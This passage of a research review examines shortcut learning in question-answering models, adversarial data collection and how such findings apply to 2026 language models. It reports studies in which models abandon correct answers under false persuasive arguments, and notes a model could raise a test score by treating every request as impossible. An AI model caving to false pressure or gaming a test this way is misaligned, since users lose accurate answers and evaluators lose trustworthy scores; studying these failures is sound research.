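| Number of names in the passage of the type asked for | 2.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Number of words shared by question and passage | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
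| Answer's position relative to the question's subject | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Sentence containing the answer | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The figures for people come from scoring SQuAD's annotators against one another. People have more trouble with long answers than the models do, probably because it is harder to say exactly where a long answer begins and ends, so the gap for answer length is poor evidence of a shortcut. Word distance is the clearest case of a shortcut, since both models have a much larger gap than people do.

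The study fine-tuned five pre-trained models on SQuAD. Their average over the seven features ranged from 4.0 for BERT to 2.8 for RoBERTa-large, compared with 2.2 for people. T5, a text-generating model, averaged 3.0, slightly more than RoBERTa-large, but had the best accuracy on three other datasets. Mikula and colleagues also tested two models trained on many tasks at once, without further training. T0, whose training excluded SQuAD, averaged 5.1, and Flan-T5, whose training included it, averaged 2.3.

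### Less reliance without better transfer

Mikula and colleagues then tried three debiasing methods on BERT, targeting one feature at a time. Resampling repeats examples from the smaller part of the training data until both parts are the same size. LearnedMixin trains the model alongside a deliberately biased one, so that it learns mainly what the biased model can't predict. Confidence regularisation lowers the model's confidence on examples that are easy for the biased model. The table averages the results over six features, leaving out the sentence containing the answer.

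| Method | Prediction bias for the targeted feature | EM on the harder part | Change in F1 on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 | 75.1 | not applicable |
| Resampling | 2.9 | 74.4 | −0.5 |
| LearnedMixin | 2.3 | 71.6 | −5.3 |
| Confidence regularisation | 4.6 | 76.1 | +2.3 |

LearnedMixin reduced reliance on shortcuts the most but also lost the most accuracy on the other datasets (AdversarialQA, Natural Questions and TriviaQA). Confidence regularisation was the only method that improved overall results on them, and it barely changed reliance. When aimed at word distance, it raised the Natural Questions score by 7.5 points even though the bias grew from 8.6 to 9.7, so lower reliance can't explain the gain.

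Suppressing one shortcut can also strengthen another. LearnedMixin removed the measured bias for matching names but increased the bias for word distance by 3.8 points. Its poor results may partly reflect tuning, since Mikula and colleagues chose its settings using word distance alone. When used against that bias, it lost only 1.3 points on the other datasets. The researchers ran each experiment only once, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

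### A model trained on AdversarialQA

The same study trained RoBERTa-large on three other datasets, including AdversarialQA, and used the same SQuAD questions to measure reliance on shortcuts. The last column gives EM on questions whose answers are far from any question word in the passage, where the word-distance shortcut fails.

| Training data | Word distance | Keyword similarity | Matching names | Shared words | Answer length | EM where word distance fails |
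|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 4.8 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 10.9 | 82.4 |
| AdversarialQA | 1.7 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 12.4 | 80.1 |
| Natural Questions | 3.6 | 0.0 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 8.2 | 71.6 |
| TriviaQA | 5.2 | 4.8 | 3.9 | 4.5 | 43.2 | 52.2 |
| People | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 13.6 | 81.1 |

The model trained on SQuAD is more biased than people are by word distance, keyword similarity and matching names. Of the three other training datasets, only AdversarialQA reduced all three biases. Excluding answer length, the average bias across the other six features is 1.4 for the SQuAD model, 0.6 for the AdversarialQA model and 0.3 for people. Mikula and colleagues count this as support for adversarial collection.

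However, the model trained on AdversarialQA is less accurate than the SQuAD-trained model on both parts. Its score is 2.3 points lower where the word-distance shortcut fails and about 5 points lower where the shortcut works. Some loss is expected when a model trained on other questions is tested on SQuAD, and the smaller loss where the shortcut fails is what we would see if the model relied less on word distance. But a developer who wants fewer errors on questions where the shortcut fails would not get them from this training, at least on SQuAD.

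The drop from 4.8 to 1.7 also makes the relative change look larger than it is. The estimate leaves out about five points, and with those added back, the raw gap falls from about 10 points to about 7. The comparison may also favour AdversarialQA, because Mikula and colleagues chose the thresholds to maximise the bias of a model trained on SQuAD. Another threshold might reveal a larger bias in the other models.

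Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, repeated the experiment with more datasets. They measured reliance as the percentage drop in accuracy when the shortcut doesn't apply. RoBERTa-large's average drop was 2.79 after training on AdversarialQA, 3.09 on NewsQA, 3.17 on SQuAD and 3.22 on Natural Questions, but 15.28 on TriviaQA and 16.21 on SearchQA. AdversarialQA again has the lowest figure, but the figure for NewsQA, whose questions weren't written to fool a model, is only 0.30 higher. The model trained on AdversarialQA still relied significantly on three of the seven shortcuts.

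Štefánik and colleagues also checked whether accuracy on other datasets indicates how much a model relies on shortcuts. They ranked ten SQuAD-trained models by average reliance and by score on each dataset, then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.81 for TriviaQA, 0.76 for AdversarialQA and 0.75 for NewsQA, but only 0.25 for SearchQA and 0.09 for Natural Questions. For SQuAD's own validation set it was 0.70, higher than for either of those last two.

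These correlations are rough because they come from only ten models, but they suggest that a higher score on Natural Questions, like the one *Beat the AI* reports for models trained on questions that beat BiDAF, is almost no evidence of whether a model relies on shortcuts. A high score on AdversarialQA is more informative when all the models were trained on SQuAD, but much less so for a model trained on adversarial questions, which would be expected to do well on similar questions whether or not it uses shortcuts.

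### Inoculation by fine-tuning

A model that fails a hard test may lack the ability the test requires, or may just never have seen similar examples. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, propose a way to tell these apart. They take a model trained on an ordinary dataset, train it further on a few examples from the hard test, and measure its accuracy on the rest of the hard test and on the original test.

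- If the model catches up on the hard test and keeps its original accuracy, the original training data probably lacked variety.
- If neither score changes, the model probably can't learn what the test requires, at least from a few examples.
- If its original accuracy falls, the two datasets conflict in some way, perhaps because one has an artefact that the other lacks.

They tried this on natural language inference, using tests that add a meaningless phrase such as "and true is true" to the second sentence. After training on 100 examples, one model closed over 90% of the gap between its scores on the original and hard tests, without losing accuracy on the original test. On tests with spelling errors, extra examples barely helped.

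A model can score higher on a hard test without learning the skill it is meant to measure, as results on a test of numerical reasoning suggest. One model closed the whole gap after training on 100 examples, but its original accuracy fell substantially. It seems unlikely to have learned arithmetic from so few examples. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules solve 82% of this test. For instance, 95% of the examples with "more than" or "less than" in the second sentence have the label "neutral".

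The result for question answering is similar. On SQuAD with Jia and Liang's distractor sentences added, BiDAF closed more than 60% of the gap after 400 examples but lost about 7% on ordinary SQuAD. A second model, QANet, did much the same. Liu and colleagues think the models learned that the distractor always comes last, as Jia and Liang's retrained BiDAF apparently had. Varying the distractor's position and other details during training improved accuracy on all the adversarial tests in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018).

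In *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, Chen and Tanrikulu (2024) checked for the position artefact by shuffling each passage's sentences. Their small ELECTRA model initially answered 45% of questions correctly when the passage contained a distractor and 75% when it did not. They then inoculated the model with the examples on which its F1 varied most during training. They reported large gains on the full set of distractor examples with little loss elsewhere, but that set presumably includes the examples used for inoculation.

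In multiple-choice reading comprehension, *Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models* (2020) found that training RoBERTa on one kind of automatic attack generally lowered its scores on the others, though it sometimes raised scores on related attacks. Questions written by people are more varied, but training on them doesn't seem to stop irrelevant text from distracting models. *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* found that adding AdversarialQA to SQuAD barely changed how often an irrelevant sentence altered RoBERTa's answer.

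Inoculation can also mislead when used on adversarially collected data, because it tests a model only on the hard questions and the original kind. When Kaushik and colleagues took questions from Google searches and added only questions that had fooled a model, RoBERTa did worse on the MRQA sets. Inoculation would not have detected that loss, and the added questions would have seemed only to supply missing variety.

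### Artefacts in DROP and Quoref

If adversarial collection reliably removes artefacts, the resulting datasets should offer models few shortcuts. *DROP* (2019), which introduced the dataset of the same name, reports that simple heuristics did badly on the dataset's questions and presents this as a hopeful sign that its biases are small.

Models trained on DROP can still answer some questions without the intended reasoning. Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2021), in *Numerical reasoning in machine reading comprehension tasks*, tested six of them on 6,848 numerical questions. When the words of each question were put in random order, most models still scored between 35 and 61 F1. A person can often guess what a scrambled question meant, so these scores alone don't show that the models skip the reasoning. But when the models were given only the first five words of each question, such as "How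 many years did it", most kept about a third of their correct answers.

Replacing the passage with an unrelated one gives stronger evidence. NAQANet, the model released with DROP, originally answered 635 of 998 comparison questions correctly (64%), not far above the 50% expected from guessing. With unrelated passages, it still got 98% of those 635 right, so it had apparently been choosing between the two options named in the question without using the passage. NumNet+, a stronger model, kept only 22% of its correct answers when the passages were replaced, so models don't have to use this shortcut to answer the questions.

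Quoref has similar problems. Its questions were meant to require working out which expressions refer to the same person or thing. Dasigi, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Quoref*, put a SQuAD-trained BERT in the loop so that writers would avoid questions with obvious verbal clues. Wu, Moosavi and colleagues (2020), in *Coreference Reasoning in Machine Reading Comprehension*, trained models on deliberately incomplete inputs to see how many questions they could still answer, both in Quoref and in a set generated from CoNLL-2012, a collection of texts in which annotators had marked such expressions.

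| What the model sees in training | Quoref (% solved) | CoNLL-2012 (% solved) | New questions (% solved) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the sentence most similar to the question | 50.7 | 9.9 | 35.4 |
| The passage and the question word | 23.0 | 13.1 | 13.6 |
| The passage without the question | 21.5 | 11.6 | 11.6 |

A student wrote the 200 new questions about Quoref passages without a model in the loop, following a rule that the two linked expressions must be in different sentences. The new questions offer fewer shortcuts by all three measures, and recent models scored 13 to 18 points lower on them than on Quoref. A good rule may therefore remove a known shortcut more effectively than a model in the loop. But one student wrote all the questions, and the incomplete-input models were presumably trained on Quoref, which would put them at a disadvantage on any new set.

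Wu and colleagues point out that Quoref's model in the loop had been trained only on SQuAD. It may have failed to answer questions because they were unfamiliar, and it could not have screened out clues that exist only in Quoref. An updated model might have caught more of these clues. The results show that artefacts survive adversarial collection, but they can't show whether it reduces them, because neither dataset has a matching set of standard questions.

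### The missing experiment

Three kinds of evidence bear on the hypothesis, and a good result in one doesn't imply a good result in the next.

| Evidence | What exists for adversarial collection | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer artefacts in the data | Questions in AdversarialQA share less wording with their passages than SQuAD's do | Different writers, and artefacts remain in DROP and Quoref |
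| Less reliance in the model | Smaller gaps after training on AdversarialQA than on SQuAD | Neither randomised nor matched in size |
| Better accuracy elsewhere | Randomised comparisons on the MRQA sets | Conflicting results |

Wallace and colleagues ran twenty rounds of adversarial data collection, which nearly removed the overlap artefact from the new data but did not improve the models' scores on HANS.

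For question answering, no published study seems to have measured shortcut reliance in models trained on randomised adversarial and standard data. Measuring it would not require new questions, because Kaushik and colleagues have released their data and Mikula and colleagues have released the code for their measure. Researchers could train RoBERTa on the matched fooling-only, random-draw and standard sets, then compare its accuracy on both parts of each split. Using all three sets would help separate the effect of trying to fool a model from the effect of keeping only the questions that succeeded.

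The thresholds should come from a model trained on none of the three sets, so that the split favours none of them. Each model would also need several training runs, because the bootstrap in Mikula and colleagues' measure accounts only for the choice of test questions. The most useful result to report would be accuracy on the questions where each shortcut fails. A rise in that accuracy after adversarial training would show that the model has learned something better than the shortcut. The gap can also shrink only because accuracy falls where the shortcut works, in which case the model relies less on the shortcut but is no less brittle.

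## Does the answer carry over to large language models?

The main experiments used models such as BERT and RoBERTa, often fine-tuned on about ten thousand questions. Current language models learn from vast amounts of text and then from many tasks before anyone adds an adversarial question, but models from 2026 still rely on superficial patterns. Fine-tuning language models on their own failures has nearly eliminated one kind of failure in one model and barely reduced it in others. Apparently nobody has run a similar randomised comparison of adversarial and standard questions on large language models, so the results of the original comparison apply to them only by analogy.

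### Answering without fine-tuning

An extractive model learns from its fine-tuning dataset what counts as an answer, and it also learns that dataset's artefacts. A large language model can answer from an instruction alone (zero-shot) or from a few examples in its prompt (in-context learning). Neither method changes the model's weights, so the model has less chance to absorb one dataset's artefacts, though it may have learned others in earlier training.

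Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, compared these approaches in over 350 models with between 11 million and 175 billion parameters. Except in the zero-shot tests, they adapted the models using SQuAD. They then tested them on SQuAD and fifteen other datasets, eleven of which are MRQA sets. Their measure is

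effective robustness = average F1 on the other datasets − average expected from the SQuAD score

The expected average comes from the trend among fully fine-tuned models. For example, if fine-tuned models that score 80 F1 on SQuAD typically average 50 on other datasets, a model that scores 80 on SQuAD and averages 56 on the others has an effective robustness of 6.

Fine-tuned models with similar SQuAD scores also had similar scores on other datasets, whatever their architecture or size. Two training methods designed to improve robustness, RXF and FreeLB, made no noticeable difference. Zero-shot and in-context models did better on the other datasets than fine-tuned models with the same SQuAD scores. This advantage shrank when Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-style models on more SQuAD examples, from 16 up to 1,024.

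The best in-context model's accuracy was more consistent across datasets than the best fine-tuned model's, but it wasn't higher. The fine-tuned model scored more than ten points higher on SQuAD, and the two scored about the same on the other datasets.

The study also provides little evidence about adversarial collection, because it varied the training method and not the source of the questions. RXF and FreeLB alter the numbers that represent the words, without adding new questions. Training on different questions can move a model off the trend. In the randomised study, adding questions that had fooled BERT barely changed RoBERTa's accuracy on the original kind of question but lowered its MRQA average.

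A high score on other datasets also does not mean that a model relies less on shortcuts. Among the ten SQuAD-trained models that Štefánik and colleagues compared, T5-large scored highest on both NewsQA and Natural Questions. Its accuracy dropped by an average of 4.65% where shortcuts failed, compared with 3.61% for the least reliant model, a version of ELECTRA. Most of that difference comes from answer length, though, so it is weak evidence that T5-large uses shortcuts more.

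### Shortcuts in models from 2026

In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. A short distance is usually a good reason to walk, and the assistants apparently followed that cue without considering the purpose of the trip.

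Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Model Says Walk* that a correct answer to such a question proves little. A model may say "drive" because it has noticed that the car must come along, or because it treats driving as the safe choice. To distinguish these reasons, they wrote CORE-100, a set of 100 pairs of scenarios. In one scenario of each pair, an unstated requirement rules out the tempting option. In the other, a small edit removes that requirement, for instance by replacing a couch with a lamp. Human raters confirmed that the edit changed which option was better.

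If a model chooses the cautious option with probability p_A when the requirement applies and p_R when it doesn't, its selectivity is p_A − p_R. A model that always makes the same choice scores 0. The table shows results for five of the ten models, in the versions available in July 2026. Several of their developers have since released newer models.

| Model | Cautious choice, requirement applies (%) | Cautious choice, requirement removed (%) | Selectivity |
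|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99 | 12 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99 | 17 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92 | 31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80 | 39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96 | 10 | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first in the first column but fourth of the ten models on selectivity. The human figure is somewhat optimistic because the same ratings were used to select the test scenarios. Models also still often miss requirements that an object be present, as in the car wash scenario. GPT-5.4 chose correctly only 47% of the time on scenarios of this kind.

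In seven open-weight models, Li and colleagues could directly measure the preference for walking over driving as they varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. Distance should make no difference to someone going to wash a car, because they need to bring it. But in every model, the preference for walking fell with distance much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop. The need to bring the car only shifted the preference towards driving at every distance. GPT-OSS-120B answered the car-wash question correctly because its preference for walking was already weak, even for a coffee shop 10 metres away.

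People collecting adversarial data to fool these models would probably write mostly questions in which a hidden requirement applies. A model trained only on those could learn to choose the cautious option every time, much as a model trained only on examples where the overlap rule fails could learn to avoid the most similar sentence. Adding matching questions without the requirement would penalise that habit.

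*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents a harder test, SaliTrap. Its 1,145 requests look like planning problems full of numbers but rest on something impossible, such as fuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. A model passes if it identifies the impossibility and declines the task. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 54.8% of the time and GPT-5.5 45.5%, while eight of the twelve models passed less than 30% of the time. Pass rates were lower on requests with more irrelevant numbers.

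These rates don't show how often models fail in everyday use, because Wu and colleagues rewrote and selected requests until a strong model failed them. They also examined cases in which a model had identified the problem but complied anyway. Once they removed the original task, the model could often supply the relevant fact. This suggests that the model failed to apply facts it had already learned, so further training might need to focus more on when to use such facts than on teaching new ones.

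Evidence from more conventional question answering is harder to interpret. Language models can answer some multiple-choice questions from the options alone, but this is not enough to show that they take a shortcut when they also have the question. *BenchMarker* (2026) found that models were much more accurate on the questions they could answer from the options alone. After taking into account how models had reached their answers, however, it found that they were slightly less accurate on questions whose options it judged to contain a shortcut.

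*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports another shortcut, in which models associate the grammatical form of a question with a subject area. The paper describes its results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 as speculative because those models' training data could not be confirmed. It includes no tests of reasoning models.

### Fine-tuning on a model's own failures

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, fine-tuned language models on questions they had answered correctly and then got wrong under pressure. The yes-or-no questions covered general facts, medical research and whether a message is hateful. The pressure was up to four false arguments for the opposite answer, written by GPT-4o and shown to the model after its first answer.

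For each of six models, the researchers took 500 such failures, trained the model on 400 and kept 100 for testing. The training taught models to identify the persuasive tactic and keep the right answer. For comparison, they also instructed the original model to maintain correct answers.

Their robustness score is the percentage of questions on which the model does not switch from a right answer to a wrong one, so it includes questions the model gets wrong from the start. The last column of the table excludes those questions by subtracting the switched answers from the answers that were initially right.

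| Model | Robustness, no defence | Robustness, instruction only | Robustness, fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, right before and after persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.1 | 95.0 | 98.6 | 92.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.7 | 72.1 | 79.3 | 71.2 |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 33.1 | 59.5 | 63.1 | 55.1 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 39.2 | 41.8 | 41.4 | 34.2 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 13.1 | 39.2 | 13.7 | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 9.1 | 24.5 | 11.5 | 3.6 |

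Fine-tuning made GPT-4o-mini, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5-72B much more robust, but the instruction alone produced most of that gain. For the two Llama models, the instruction worked much better than fine-tuning. Some of the differences between models may come from the training method, because Huang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service and the others with QLoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. All six models are also smaller or older than the leading models of 2026.

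The improvement was sensitive to small changes in the prompt. When the researchers also asked for a confidence score with each answer, the fine-tuned Mistral 7B's robustness fell from 79.3 to 51.2, even though the failures used for training came from both kinds of prompt. Qwen 2.5-72B's robustness fell from 63.1 to 33.9.

The study cannot show that failures make especially good training examples, because it did not train a model on the same kind of response to questions the model had *not* failed. The score also counts a switch only when the model was right at first and the arguments supported the wrong answer, so a model could score perfectly by never changing its answer. To rule this out, the test would need cases in which the user correctly points out a mistake, like the paired scenarios in CORE-100. The main results include no such cases and no test on another kind of failure.

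*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested whether training transfers to new failures in models that answer questions about images. It collected 124 misleading patterns on which such models rely, and even the best of fifteen models often relied on them. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples improved accuracy on patterns absent from the training data, which suggests that a model can learn to avoid shortcuts more generally, but overall performance fell.

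### Selecting problems by difficulty in reinforcement learning

Developers who train language models with reinforcement learning often select problems by how frequently the current model solves them. This is related to adversarial collection, but nobody has to write questions to fool the model, and the most useful problems are usually ones it solves only some of the time.

The reason is easiest to see with GRPO, the method that compares several answers to the same problem. Suppose the model produces eight answers, and each earns a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The training signal for answer i is

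signal = (reward of answer i − average reward of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight rewards

A positive signal makes the model more likely to produce that answer again, and a negative one makes it less likely.

| Correct answers out of 8 | Signal for each correct answer | Signal for each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none exist | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
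| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none exist |

If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from comparing them. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance of getting both right and wrong answers among the eight is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. That is 99% for a problem it solves half the time, 57% for one it solves a tenth of the time, and 8% for one it solves once in a hundred attempts. Dropping problems that the model almost always or almost never solves therefore saves computation.

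Training could weaken or strengthen a shortcut. Suppose six of the eight answers use a shortcut that fails, and the other two reach the correct answer through sound reasoning. Each sound answer gets a signal of +1.73, so training weakens the shortcut. But if the shortcut happens to work on another problem, and the only wrong answer comes from a slip in otherwise sound reasoning, that answer gets −2.65 and training strengthens the shortcut.

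Reinforcement learning has particular trouble with the most entrenched shortcuts. If the model always uses a shortcut that fails on a certain kind of question, all eight answers are wrong and there is no training signal. Fine-tuning on adversarial questions avoids this problem because it trains the model on the human answer. Reinforcement learning would need an easier version of the question, a hint, or enough attempts to produce an occasional right answer.

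It is unclear whether anyone has measured how this kind of selection affects shortcut use. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* and *SPICE* report that choosing problems of suitable difficulty improves accuracy, but that doesn't show whether a model relies less on shortcuts. A direct test would train the same model with and without the selection and compare its reliance on known shortcuts.

### Difficult for which models?

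Some well-known tests of language models were also built by selecting questions that existing models got wrong. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. The question writers saw answers from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep a question only if at least one answer was wrong. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions released in 2025, also excludes questions that leading models of the time could answer.

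SimpleQA largely avoids the faulty questions that adversarial selection tends to accumulate. Wei and colleagues had a second person answer each question independently and kept only the questions on which the two answers agreed. From a third person's answers to 1,000 of these questions, they estimated that about 3% of the set was faulty.

In 2024, GPT-4o answered 38.2% of SimpleQA's questions correctly, and OpenAI's newer o1-preview answered 42.7% correctly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wasn't used to select the questions, answered 28.9% correctly, so the questions were also hard for a model from outside OpenAI. But it declined to answer 35% of them, compared with 1% for GPT-4o, and was right more often than GPT-4o when it did answer. These scores don't show how hard the questions are for 2026 models.

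Such difficulty can fade quickly. In Sung and colleagues' year-by-year comparison, models had overtaken people on FM2 and Bamboogle by 2022. Bamboogle's questions mostly require combining two facts, as in "What is the capital of the second largest state in the US by area?", and models probably learned to do this. For FM2, Sung and colleagues suggest that models either got better at checking facts or had seen similar claims in training.

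More recent pass rates on SaliTrap also vary between versions, rising from 44.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 54.8% for Opus 4.7, and from 41.2% for GPT-5.4 to 45.5% for GPT-5.5. The improvement was uneven. On requests where a tool lacks a property the task needs, Claude's pass rate rose only from 27.2% to 30.3%, while GPT's rose from 36.9% to 52.8%.

A higher score on any of these tests does not show that a model uses fewer shortcuts. A model can improve on SimpleQA by memorising more facts, and on SaliTrap by becoming more suspicious of every request, because every request in it is impossible. Even on CORE-100, where making the same choice every time gets no credit, selectivity measures only whether the model's choice changes with the requirement, not how the model makes that choice.
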